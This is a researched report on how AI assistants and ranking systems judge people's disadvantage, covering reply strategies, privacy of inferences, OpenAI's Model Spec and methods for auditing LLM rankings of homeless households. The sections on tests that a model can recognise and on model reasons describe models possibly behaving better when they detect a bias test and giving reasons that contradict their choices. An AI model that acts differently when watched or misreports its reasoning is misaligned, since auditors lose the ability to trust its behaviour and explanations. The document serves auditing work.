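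The expected cost of offering both routes, for example, is 3 + 0.05 × 100*p*, or 3 + 5*p*.

| First reply | Expected cost | *p* = 2% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore need | 100*p* | 2.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| Assume need | 40(1 − *p*) | 39.2 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask first | 4 + 20*p* | 4.4 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| Offer both routes | 3 + 5*p* | 3.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Offering both routes has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 3% and 82%. Below that range, it is better to ignore need, as with a general question about what a word means. Above it, the assistant might as well assume need. An assistant that can't estimate *p* well loses little by offering both routes, because on these numbers the loss is never more than 8, compared with up to 40 for wrongly assuming need and up to 100 for ignoring it.

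The result changes if the two routes have little in common. A monthly budget for someone with no savings looks very different from one for someone with £20,000, and an answer containing both would be long. Suppose the combined answer carries a loss of 10 for everyone, and one in four people in need can't find the advice that applies to them. With *p* at 50%, its loss rises to 22.5, and asking first becomes the best reply at 14. But if half of those in need close the window when they see a question, asking first has a loss of 29, which is worse than the combined answer.

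Giving extra priority to the worst off also changes the result. If losses to people in need count double, the range of probabilities in which offering both routes is best shifts down to between about 1.6% and 74%. The assistant should then assume need at a lower probability, and has less reason to ignore it.

The reply in the example combines two of the four by offering both routes and then asking a question. People who don't answer still have the advice, so the question can do them little harm. This combination is probably the best default for most letters of this kind.

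### Whether the question humiliates people

Wolff's worry about *shameful revelation* applies to some claims for unemployment benefit. Someone who has been out of work for a year, when jobs are plentiful, may have to convince an official that nobody will hire them. They may not even have admitted this to themselves. A chatbot that asks about money could push far more people into similar admissions.

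The procedure avoids the worst of this because the couple get the adviser's number whether or not they say what they can pay, and they don't have to prove anything. The assistant also asks only about one sum before one date, which is much less revealing than a question about income or benefits. Anderson's complaint about judging who is responsible for their troubles suggests that the assistant should also not ask why the couple fell behind. It can make an exception if the reason could help their case in court, for example if the landlord had refused to repair the heating, but it should then say that this is why it is asking.

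Some people may also find it easier to tell a machine about their problems. After five days of talking to a chatbot, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study were more comfortable asking one for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. But they had agreed to talk to a chatbot, so they may have been more open to it than most people. Participants whose model had no personal information, or only a memory of earlier conversations, also became less comfortable asking people for advice. That is a concern for someone facing eviction, who may need a human adviser to go to court with them. An assistant should make it easier to contact an adviser, perhaps by drafting what to say.

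None of this fully answers the objection. People can still infer from a polite, optional question that the assistant thinks they might be short of money, and some will find that humiliating. In the budget example, if being asked harms each person in need by 12 units, the harm from asking first rises from 14 to 20, which is no better than assuming need. This is another reason to prefer an answer that doesn't require asking. The objection is stronger when help depends on disclosure, as it would if the charity used a chatbot to take applications for its flat. In that case, the charity should let people apply through a caseworker instead, without losing their place.

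### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues studied what happens when people see what a model could conclude about them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users gave their chat histories to a research tool, which drew inferences about their identity, relationships, goals and so on. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the inferences because they stood out, and the other half were those the tool ranked as most sensitive of the rest.

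People were mostly curious. They rated their comfort with the inferences 4.0 out of 5 on average, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman, on learning that the tool had inferred she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't think the inference was wrong, but she hadn't expected the tool to make it from her conversations.

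These averages give some support to telling people where a judgement comes from, though they don't prove that removing the surprise would remove the discomfort. Participants used the evidence behind each inference to decide whether to correct it or restrict its use.

Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of them. Their comfort also depended on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their weak points, such as health conditions. Being behind on the rent is a similar weak point, since a payday lender could exploit it. An assistant should therefore not pass on a judgement that someone is in need, even if users accept its use within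 the conversation.

The high average comfort probably doesn't carry over to people in serious trouble. The participants were mostly young, knew a lot about AI and were willing to run their chat histories through a stranger's software. The researchers didn't recruit people in hardship, and the inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so ChatGPT may draw different ones. Nearly half of the people Wang and colleagues surveyed were concerned once they knew what a model could infer, even though the texts weren't their own. Someone amused that a model has inferred their interest in acting may feel quite differently if it has inferred that they can't pay the rent.

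### False claims, silence and absent people

Some users will falsely claim hardship. In most conversations this hardly matters, because someone who pretends to be broke is referred to a free debt adviser, who can check the claim. Demanding proof from everyone would mainly burden the people telling the truth. If the assistant hands out something scarce, such as a fee waiver, the organisation should check claims outside the conversation and ask everyone for the same documents.

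A true claim of hardship doesn't justify every request. Suppose someone writes that they will become homeless unless the assistant makes them a false payslip. Without deciding whether they are lying, the assistant can take the hardship at face value, refuse to forge the payslip, and help them look for a guarantor or a deposit scheme.

Users who never mention their circumstances are harder to help. The assistant can name the circumstances that matter and let users decide whether they apply. It might say, "If you have children at home or a long-term illness, tell the housing adviser, because it may change what help you can get." A user can act on that without telling the assistant anything. This method works only if the assistant knows which circumstances matter and keeps the list short. Where an undisclosed condition would make ordinary advice dangerous, as in the diet example, the assistant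 should give the warning before the advice, because a frightened 17-year-old may not answer a question about her health.

The person worst affected may also not be the user. Suppose the relative who is housing the mother and her two children asks for help with a message telling them to leave by Friday. The mother is worse off than the relative, but the assistant has heard only the relative's side and can't ask for hers. Refusing to help seems wrong because it is the relative's home, and the relative would probably send a harsher message without the assistant's help. The assistant can suggest giving a few weeks' notice, explain that this would give the mother time to apply for housing, and offer to include the local housing office's number. It shouldn't speculate about why she has nowhere else to go.

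The couple might also ask for help applying for the charity's flat, and any advantage they gain could keep another household from getting it. The assistant should help them describe their circumstances fully and accurately, which also helps the charity. It shouldn't exaggerate, because the man in the car isn't there to object. Even honest help can be unfair if only some applicants have an assistant, so the charity should ask everyone the same factual questions and give no credit for how well the answers are written.

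### OpenAI's rules and its estimates of age

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, posted on 29 October 2026. One is care, which includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That wording covers the mother on the sofa as well as the relative asking for help. A new part of the Model Spec explains how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want.

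Some of the procedure has support in the version published a year earlier, in which OpenAI (2025) told models to notice which of their actions depend on assumptions about the user and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, which could include a made-up story of hardship.

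Rules this general still leave a lot to the model's judgment. A model can act with care whether it asks the couple what they can pay, guesses, or offers both routes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case would be a user whose saved conversations mention unpaid bills and who asks which expensive phone to buy. The Model Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer who relies on these rules should therefore test whether the model follows them.

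OpenAI goes further for teenagers. Its *updating model spec with teen protections* sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, with an emphasis on prevention, transparency and early intervention. To apply them, ChatGPT classifies some users as teens and changes its answers to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to narrow answers about weapons and security systems for these users, even in chats that seem harmless. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a 16-year-old might then get less help with a burglar alarm after a break-in.

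When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, it gave people the teen version if the system was unsure of their age. Misclassified adults could restore full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie. Some adults therefore have to submit a photo of themselves to correct the system's mistake. This is still a workable way to handle errors about age, because everyone has a definite age and can usually prove it.

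A developer shouldn't copy this method for hardship. No identity card shows whether someone is poor, and asking users to prove that they aren't would be a new kind of shameful revelation. Giving narrower answers by default would also be harmful, because people in financial trouble often need more information. But users should still have the right to correct the system. If an assistant has shortened a budget because it thinks money is tight, it should say so and give the full version to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason.

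## Auditing judgements of disadvantage

People can rarely tell when a system has misjudged them, because they see only their own result. To find such mistakes, an auditor has to run many judgements, change one thing at a time and compare the results. Researchers have seldom done this for algorithms in homeless services. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reviewed 57 papers on such algorithms and found that only 9 examined fairness or bias.

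### What to record

An auditor needs enough information to repeat a judgement without asking anyone what happened. The charity's record on the man in the car might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition used | No safe indoor place to sleep for the next three months, as the trustees approved it in March |
| Stated facts | He sleeps in his car (application form, confirmed by a caseworker) |
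| Inferred facts | He has no family nearby (from a blank next-of-kin box) |
| What the system did | Put him in the top group |
| What the caseworker did | Agreed, after phoning him |
| Set-up | Model version, full prompt, order of the files |

An auditor needs the definition to tell whether the definition was bad or the system misapplied a good one. Separating stated facts from inferred ones shows where the system guessed. Here the guess is poor, because people leave that box blank for many reasons, and an auditor can check whether his place depended on it. The auditor also needs to know the set-up, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the order of the files can change the result.

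### Contradictions and repeat runs

An auditor can test whether the system's judgements are consistent without deciding who is really worst off. The auditor has the system compare people two at a time and looks for answers that no single ranking could match. For example, the system might judge Bo worse off than Cy, Cy worse off than Di, and Di worse off than Bo. Statisticians call this a *circular triad*.

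Suppose there are five people, and a "win" means that the system judged someone the worse off of a pair. Ada wins all 4 of her comparisons. Bo beats Cy and Eve, Cy beats Di and Eve, Di beats Bo, and Eve beats Di. The wins are therefore 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. In any group of three that is not circular, exactly one person beats the other two, so we can count those groups and subtract them from the total:

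$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the number of wins for person *i*. Ada beats both of the others in 6 groups, and Bo and Cy do so in 1 each. Five people form 10 groups of three, so 2 are circular. The *coefficient of consistency* compares this with the largest possible number:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} \text{ for odd } n, \quad \frac{n(n^2-4)}{24} \text{ for even } n$$

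For five people the maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A system that flipped a coin for every pair would make a quarter of the groups circular on average, which gives a coefficient near 0 on a long list. But with only three applicants there is one group, so the same system would get a perfect 1 three times out of four. The charity should therefore run this test on a longer list of made-up files.

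*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same people, such as those from two runs of the same system. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a second run moves the last of five people up to second place, 7 of the 10 pairs keep their order and 3 reverse, so tau is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, close to 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

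Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, which may not suit an agency with few places. If the agency can house two of five people, and two runs differ only in the order of the second and third, tau is still 0.8, but a different person gets a home. An auditor should also report how often the group that would get help changes between runs.

*Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel and colleagues, distinguishes consistency within a run from agreement between runs. A system that shuffled the applicants at random at the start of each run and answered every comparison according to that order would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings from different runs would be unrelated. Another system could give the same contradictory answers every time and so always produce the same ranking.

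Neither measure detects a steady bias. A program that ranked applicants alphabetically by surname would get 1 on both.

### Ranking households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues have twice asked language models to rank real households that needed homeless services, with very different results.

*Street-Level AI* used records from St. Louis covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The records were confidential, so the researchers had to run the models on their own computers. They chose Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which were small and are now old. Each model saw about 40% of the possible pairs of households and decided which household in each pair should get the scarcer, more intensive kind of housing. An algorithm then turned these choices into a full ranking, giving a household more credit for being chosen over others that were often chosen themselves.

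The researchers did this twice with each model. The table shows Spearman's correlation, which also ranges from −1 to 1, between the two runs and between each run and the official vulnerability score, the VI-SPDAT.

| | Llama, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
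| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in the ranking therefore depended heavily on the run. The reasons behind the rankings seemed to change too. When the researchers estimated how much each questionnaire answer affected Llama's ranking of single adults, sleeping in a car slightly raised a person's rank in one run and slightly lowered it in another. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences.

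For the 2026 study, Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models, including Llama 3 8B again, on the same records with a new prompt. Agreement between Llama's runs, measured by tau, was now between 0.88 and 0.92. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same two rankings, so the improvement is probably larger than it looks. The new prompt defined vulnerability, allowed ties and asked for a short reason, and the researchers had revised it repeatedly to make the answers more consistent. Much of the instability in the earlier study therefore probably came from the prompt. An auditor needs to test the exact prompt that the agency will use, and test again whenever somebody edits it.

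High agreement between runs also doesn't mean that each comparison is reliable. Every household in these lists took part in roughly 130 to 280 comparisons, which let many errors average out. Each of the charity's three applicants would be in only two comparisons, so errors would have less chance to average out.

Across all three models and four sets of records, the fourth from an emergency department, tau ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93 and the coefficient of consistency from 0.79 to 0.93. On a list this long, a coefficient of 0.79 means that about one in 19 groups of three was circular. Llama had the fewest circular groups on every set of records. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest agreement between runs on all four sets, but the most circular groups on three of them. The two measures, used separately, would therefore have led to different choices of model.

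The rate of contradictions stayed about the same as the lists grew. The researchers take this to mean that the models were not just confusing households with similar needs, since such close calls should make up a smaller share of a longer list. I don't think this follows. They made the shorter lists by sampling households at random from the full one, and a random group of three from a random sample is a random group from the whole list. The rate would have stayed the same whatever caused the contradictions. The same reasoning does support their advice to start with about 30 households and compare every pair. That takes 435 comparisons and gives a fair estimate of how often a model will contradict itself on the full list.

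An auditor should also check which principle the model is following. In the 2025 study, eight larger models, including GPT-4, chose between households in ten published pairs. When they saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, all but one consistently favoured the household with the lower risk, though the prompt had not told them whom to favour. An agency that wants the worst off to come first has to tell the model so, then test whether the ranking changes as it should when one household's situation gets worse.

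### Why an official score is a poor yardstick

The rankings from 2025 barely matched the VI-SPDAT, but that would be damning only if the VI-SPDAT measured need well.

Besides housing and health, the questionnaire for single adults asks about debts, arrests and risky behaviour. According to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), each adverse answer adds one point, up to 17. Scores of 0 to 3 are low priority, 4 to 7 medium, and 8 or more high. This is a deprivation score with equal weights, so a person who sleeps outside but has few other problems can score lower than someone who has a home for the week and many smaller problems.

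Some of the questions are also hard to answer honestly, such as whether someone has exchanged sex for money, sold their prescribed painkillers or threatened to harm another person. People who don't trust the interviewer may deny these things and get a lower score. That could help explain why white clients tended to score higher, although differences in how people use hospitals and other services might also contribute.

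VI-SPDAT scores also did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, according to a 2018 analysis by Allegheny County reported in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). By December 2020, the organisations behind the questionnaire had announced that they would phase it out. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports that Los Angeles now uses a revised questionnaire, and uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of who comes first.

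A model that matched the VI-SPDAT perfectly would therefore reproduce its bias, so a model that disagreed with it wouldn't necessarily be wrong. The other obvious yardsticks also have problems. Pokharel and colleagues tested how well each ranking predicted who got intensive housing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The VI-SPDAT reached 0.69 for single adults, compared with 0.62 for Llama's better run. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 0.57. But who gets housed depends on which flats are empty that week and on caseworkers' judgement, so a ranking could be excellent and still score poorly on this test.

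Two tests seem better to me. The first uses pairs in which one household has all the other's problems and more. Dominance settles who is worse off in these pairs, so a system that gets one wrong has made a mistake. In the second test, several caseworkers and former residents separately apply the charity's written definition to the same files, after someone has checked the facts. The auditor can fairly judge the system against their answer when they agree, and should expect it to leave the pair unranked when they don't.

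### Swapping the cue, then the need

To test for stereotyping, an auditor can take one application, change a cue that shouldn't matter, and see whether the result changes. But a system that ignored the whole application would pass this test, so the auditor also has to change the applicant's level of need, keeping the cue fixed, and check that the result responds.

Suppose the charity writes four versions of an application and has the system rank each against the same comparison file many times. These invented figures show how often each version ranked higher.

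| | Standard spelling | Many spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Has a spare room for three months | 20% | 22% |
| Sleeps in a car | 80% | 65% |

The system responds to need, since sleeping in a car raises the figure by 60 points for the good speller and 43 for the bad one. Bad spelling barely changes the figure for the applicant with a room, but lowers it by 15 points for the applicant in a car. The system would therefore have passed an audit that swapped the spelling only in low-need files.

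In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of this test on models that assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. They took records of 352 children's visits and added one phrase at a time about matters such as insurance, language or housing, which the prompt told the models to ignore. Before looking for bias, they ran each of the ten models five times on unchanged records and dropped one that gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases.

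Their results for Qwen 2.5 7B show why the direction of a change matters. Adding that a child had stable housing changed the model's answer in 18.8% of cases, and adding that the child was homeless or had unstable housing changed it in 18.2%. Nearly all the changes for stable housing were towards lower urgency, while most of those for homelessness or unstable housing were towards higher urgency. A count of changes alone would hide this difference, because the two rates are almost the same. Because adding almost any phrase can change a model's answer, an auditor should compare the two versions with each other as well as with the original.

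The researchers then trained this model further on triage cases. Across all the added phrases, the share of answers that changed fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. To check that the model wasn't ignoring all additions, they also added medical facts, such as that the child was having a seizure. The retrained model raised the urgency every time, compared with 85.8% of the time for the original. Larger models did not reliably change their answers less often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, changed its answer after 41% of the added phrases.

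Which facts count as cues depends on the definition. Homelessness shouldn't normally affect how urgently a child with a broken arm sees a doctor, but the charity's flat is meant for people who are homeless. The charity's trustees therefore have to go through their own definition and decide which facts the system may use, because they can't borrow a hospital's list of forbidden facts.

### Tests that a model can recognise

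Models may behave better when they see a test of racial bias, and two files that differ only in the applicant's name look like one. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models divided $10,000 among appeals that were identical except for names suggesting different races, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also told different stories, equal splits almost disappeared, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so random variation between stories raises the average even if a model has no bias.

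The gaps between racial groups also depended on the format of the question. When models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When models ranked appeals side by side, Black and white applicants did about equally well, but Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower than white ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a clear effect of race or gender after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first raised a person's rank by 0.11 places, which was about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger.

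The models in their study tied every set of applications that differed only in race, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may simply give otherwise identical applications the same place, as they should, rather than hide their preferences when they recognise a test. Either way, an obvious test reveals little about how a model treats real applicants, who differ in many ways at once. A better test rotates the names among varied files, so that over many runs each group has the strongest and weakest cases equally often.

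Names are also just one kind of cue to a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Manuel Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. A charity that finds no effect of names still has to test dialect, spelling and addresses.

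The largest differences in Lukk's study came from how people's troubles were described, not from their names. Models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff after weak sales, than to people who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job. People who had brought trouble on themselves got $691 more than people whose problems came from something stigmatised, such as drinking. People in this last group got $795 more if they said they had started treatment. The pattern was strongest in some of the most capable models.

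This is close to what surveys show about the public's views, and Lukk's benchmark scores models higher for matching them, though Lukk warns that this does not measure fairness. Matching them is a fault in a system that is supposed to put the worst off first. Someone evicted because of drinking is no less homeless than someone evicted after a layoff, and Anderson's objection to judging who is to blame applies to software too. An auditor should therefore swap the cause of a person's trouble while keeping the trouble the same. This could be the most important swap, because the effect is large and developers seem to have trained models mainly against bias about race and gender.

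### Auditing from the user's position

In all these tests, the model judges someone described in a file, but implicit personalisation affects the person who is asking. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model could pass every test about other people and still give worse advice to users who seem poor.

They propose sending the same request from different apparent users and varying three kinds of cue: names and similar markers, writing style, and what users say about themselves. The auditor should use cues that real users would give, and test them both separately and in combination. Because the answer is advice and not a decision, the auditor also has to measure qualities such as its tone, how much it covers and whether its facts are correct, and should choose these measures before seeing any results.

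For the eviction letter, the charity could send the same question three times, once with a name common among poorer families, once in a local dialect and once with the sentence "I clean offices at night". It could then check whether each answer mentions free legal help, gives the same deadline and explains the court process. The sentence about cleaning is a difficult cue because it suggests a low income but also that morning appointments may be hard. The assistant would be using this fact properly if it recommended an adviser with afternoon hours, but not if it left out the court process.

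Abeliuk and colleagues tried their method in Chile, where surnames indicate social status fairly well. They asked models in Spanish for advice on nine subjects, beginning each request with the user's name. Differences were small overall but clearer for advice about work. GPT-4o mini was warmer towards users with high-status names, with an effect size of 0.48, meaning that the average answer to them was warmer than about 68% of answers to low-status users. Qwen 2.5 7B was warmer towards low-status users, and the newer Qwen 3.6 27B showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers didn't correct for all the combinations of subject, model and measure they tried, so some of these effects may be due to chance. Even so, the differences between models mean that the charity can't rely on an audit of a different model.

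Developers can also test individual replies from real conversations. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model rewrites the conversation without names, pronouns, signs of status or emotional pressure. A fresh copy of the original model answers the rewritten version, and the auditor compares the two replies. This is a good way to find out how a remark about an unpaid bill affected an answer about phones. But replies to the same message also vary by chance, so the auditor should collect several replies to each version. The rewriting can also remove a relevant fact, such as the cleaner's working hours.

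### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

A model can give a sensible reason that had no influence on its choice, so asking the system why it ranked the man first would be unreliable, though it would take much less work. In the 2026 study of homeless households, Pokharel and colleagues found that models occasionally named one household as more vulnerable while their written reasons argued for the other. The researchers had to use another model to decide which household to count as the answer.

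A model's answers also depend on the form of the question. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When choosing from a list, the models labelled 70% of the disguised tests of racial bias as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of requests that contained no racial comparison. When answering in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised tests that way. The earlier experiments with probes also showed that a model can contain information about a user's status that it fails to report when the user asks.

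Written reasons are still worth keeping because people can check the facts in them. If the reason for the man's ranking includes a hospital stay that isn't in his file, the caseworker has found an error. But spelling may have affected the ranking even if the reason doesn't mention it, and the only way to check is to change the spelling and see whether the ranking changes.

### People the system missed

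An overall exclusion error can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 50 households are in need, 30 of them fluent in English and 20 needing an interpreter. The system finds 21 of the fluent households and 8 of the others. The exclusion error is 42% overall, but 30% for fluent households and 60% for those needing an interpreter.

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) checked the models built with Allegheny County in this way. It compared the share of at-risk Black people whom the models found with the share of at-risk white people they found, and got average ratios of 1.34 and 1.14. The researchers wanted a ratio above 1 because Black people made up 14% of the county's population but about 60% of those who later became homeless. Others would aim for equal shares. An auditor should report the figures for each group either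 way, so people can see which aim the agency chose.

Like the fairness audit in Togo, these calculations leave out people who aren't in the data. If ten more households needing an interpreter never applied because the form was in English, the true exclusion error for that group is 22 out of 30, or 73%. Official records also leave people out. Baumann notes that this probably affected a model predicting homelessness in Los Angeles from county records, since few homeless people there use county services. Combining datasets can exclude even more people. According to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the people who have VI-SPDAT assessments and those in the database of homeless services don't match one to one, so an audit limited to people in both would miss anyone who is in only one.

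The charity can look for people who are missing from its applications by asking a day centre or food bank to interview a few dozen visitors about where they sleep and whether they applied. It should also count unanswered questions by group. If people who need an interpreter leave twice as many blanks as other applicants, the charity should fix the form before adjusting the model.

Appeals are another source of information, but they are misleading on their own. Suppose the charity turns down 300 households in a year, 12 appeal and 6 succeed. Those appeals reveal 6 mistakes. If a caseworker then reviews 30 randomly chosen cases from the 288 households that didn't appeal and finds 3 mistakes, the best estimate is about 29 mistakes among those 288, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 76. People need time, confidence and paperwork to appeal, so a low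 number of appeals doesn't by itself show that the system is making few mistakes.

For each appeal, the charity should record what the person disputed, who reviewed it, how long it took and what changed. When an appeal succeeds, somebody should search the audit records for other cases with the same error. For example, if the system wrongly inferred from a blank box that a man had no family nearby, it probably made the same guess about other people.

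### Auditing conversations without building profiles

Checking whether an assistant treats poor users worse seems to require knowing which users are poor. But an archive of conversations labelled by income would be the kind of profile the assistant is supposed to avoid creating.

Made-up users avoid most of this problem, because an auditor can write hundreds of messages about eviction letters and vary the cues without learning anything about a real person. The messages should come from people who know how such letters and questions read. Former residents of the charity's flats would notice an implausible message much faster than a developer would. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend involving the communities concerned in choosing the cues and interpreting the results, and warn that translating a list of cues that works in one country isn't enough to make it work in another.

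To find out how often real users run into a problem, the charity will need volunteers. It can ask them for a few conversations and a broad income band, pay them for their time, and keep the two kinds of information apart except during the analysis. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that attaching personal details to real conversations makes it possible to identify someone even without a name. The charity should therefore delete the conversations once it has the totals and keep only results such as "free legal help appeared in 91% of answers". The legal limits on using sensitive data in audits also apply if it collects information on ethnicity or health.

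How long to keep ordinary records depends on the setting. A ranking that decides who gets a flat needs a full record until the appeal deadline has passed, because applicants may challenge it. A chat about a budget needs no such record, and logging every guess an assistant makes about users' finances would do more harm than the audit could prevent. The developer can instead limit detailed logging to test conversations.

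The system's builders and the charity's managers shouldn't be its only auditors, since the builders have reasons to hope it passes and the managers may have paid for it. An outside auditor should choose the tests and the sample, even if the charity's staff have to run the tests. Caseworkers should also be able to add tests, because they see the cases in which a ranking makes no sense.

### When to stop

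The trustees should decide what counts as failure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, it is easy to explain away a bad result from a system the charity has already bought. These limits are only examples, but they show how specific such rules need to be.

| Test | The system does not go into use if |
|---|---|
| Pairs with a known answer | It gets more than 1 in 100 wrong |
| Repeat runs | The group that would get help changes in more than 1 run in 20, and the system hasn't marked those cases as too close to rank |
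| Swapped cues | The results don't rule out a gap of 5 percentage points |
| Changed need | A clearly worse situation fails to raise someone's priority in more than 1 case in 20 |
| Missed people | One group's exclusion error is more than 10 points above another's |
| Records | An auditor can't reconstruct a past decision |

The rule for swapped cues puts the burden of proof on the system. If the rule stopped a system only when the auditor found a significant gap, almost any system would pass a test with ten messages. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, the auditor needs roughly 770 different messages in each version to reduce the margin of error on the gap to 5 percentage points. Running one message 770 times would show only how the system treats that message.

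Vohra and Ravikiran applied this standard to their own results. They had decided in advance that a penalty of 0.067 places in a ranking would matter, because Lukk had reported one of that size. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052 places. They found no clear effect in lending and triage, but they couldn't rule out a penalty of 0.067 places there.

They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their method could recover them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero. Without this check, an auditor who finds no bias can't tell whether the system is unbiased or the test is too weak to detect the bias. Mistakes in an audit can also make a system look biased when it isn't. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants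 seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the Black and white names had been on different applications. After they corrected this, the gap shrank to 0.01.

If the system fails the audit, the charity goes back to its caseworkers, who may not do any better. The auditor should test the caseworkers on the same made-up files, with the same swapped cues. If an applicant loses 15 points for bad spelling with the software and 25 with the caseworkers, the charity has two problems to fix, and turning off the software would leave applicants with the larger penalty.
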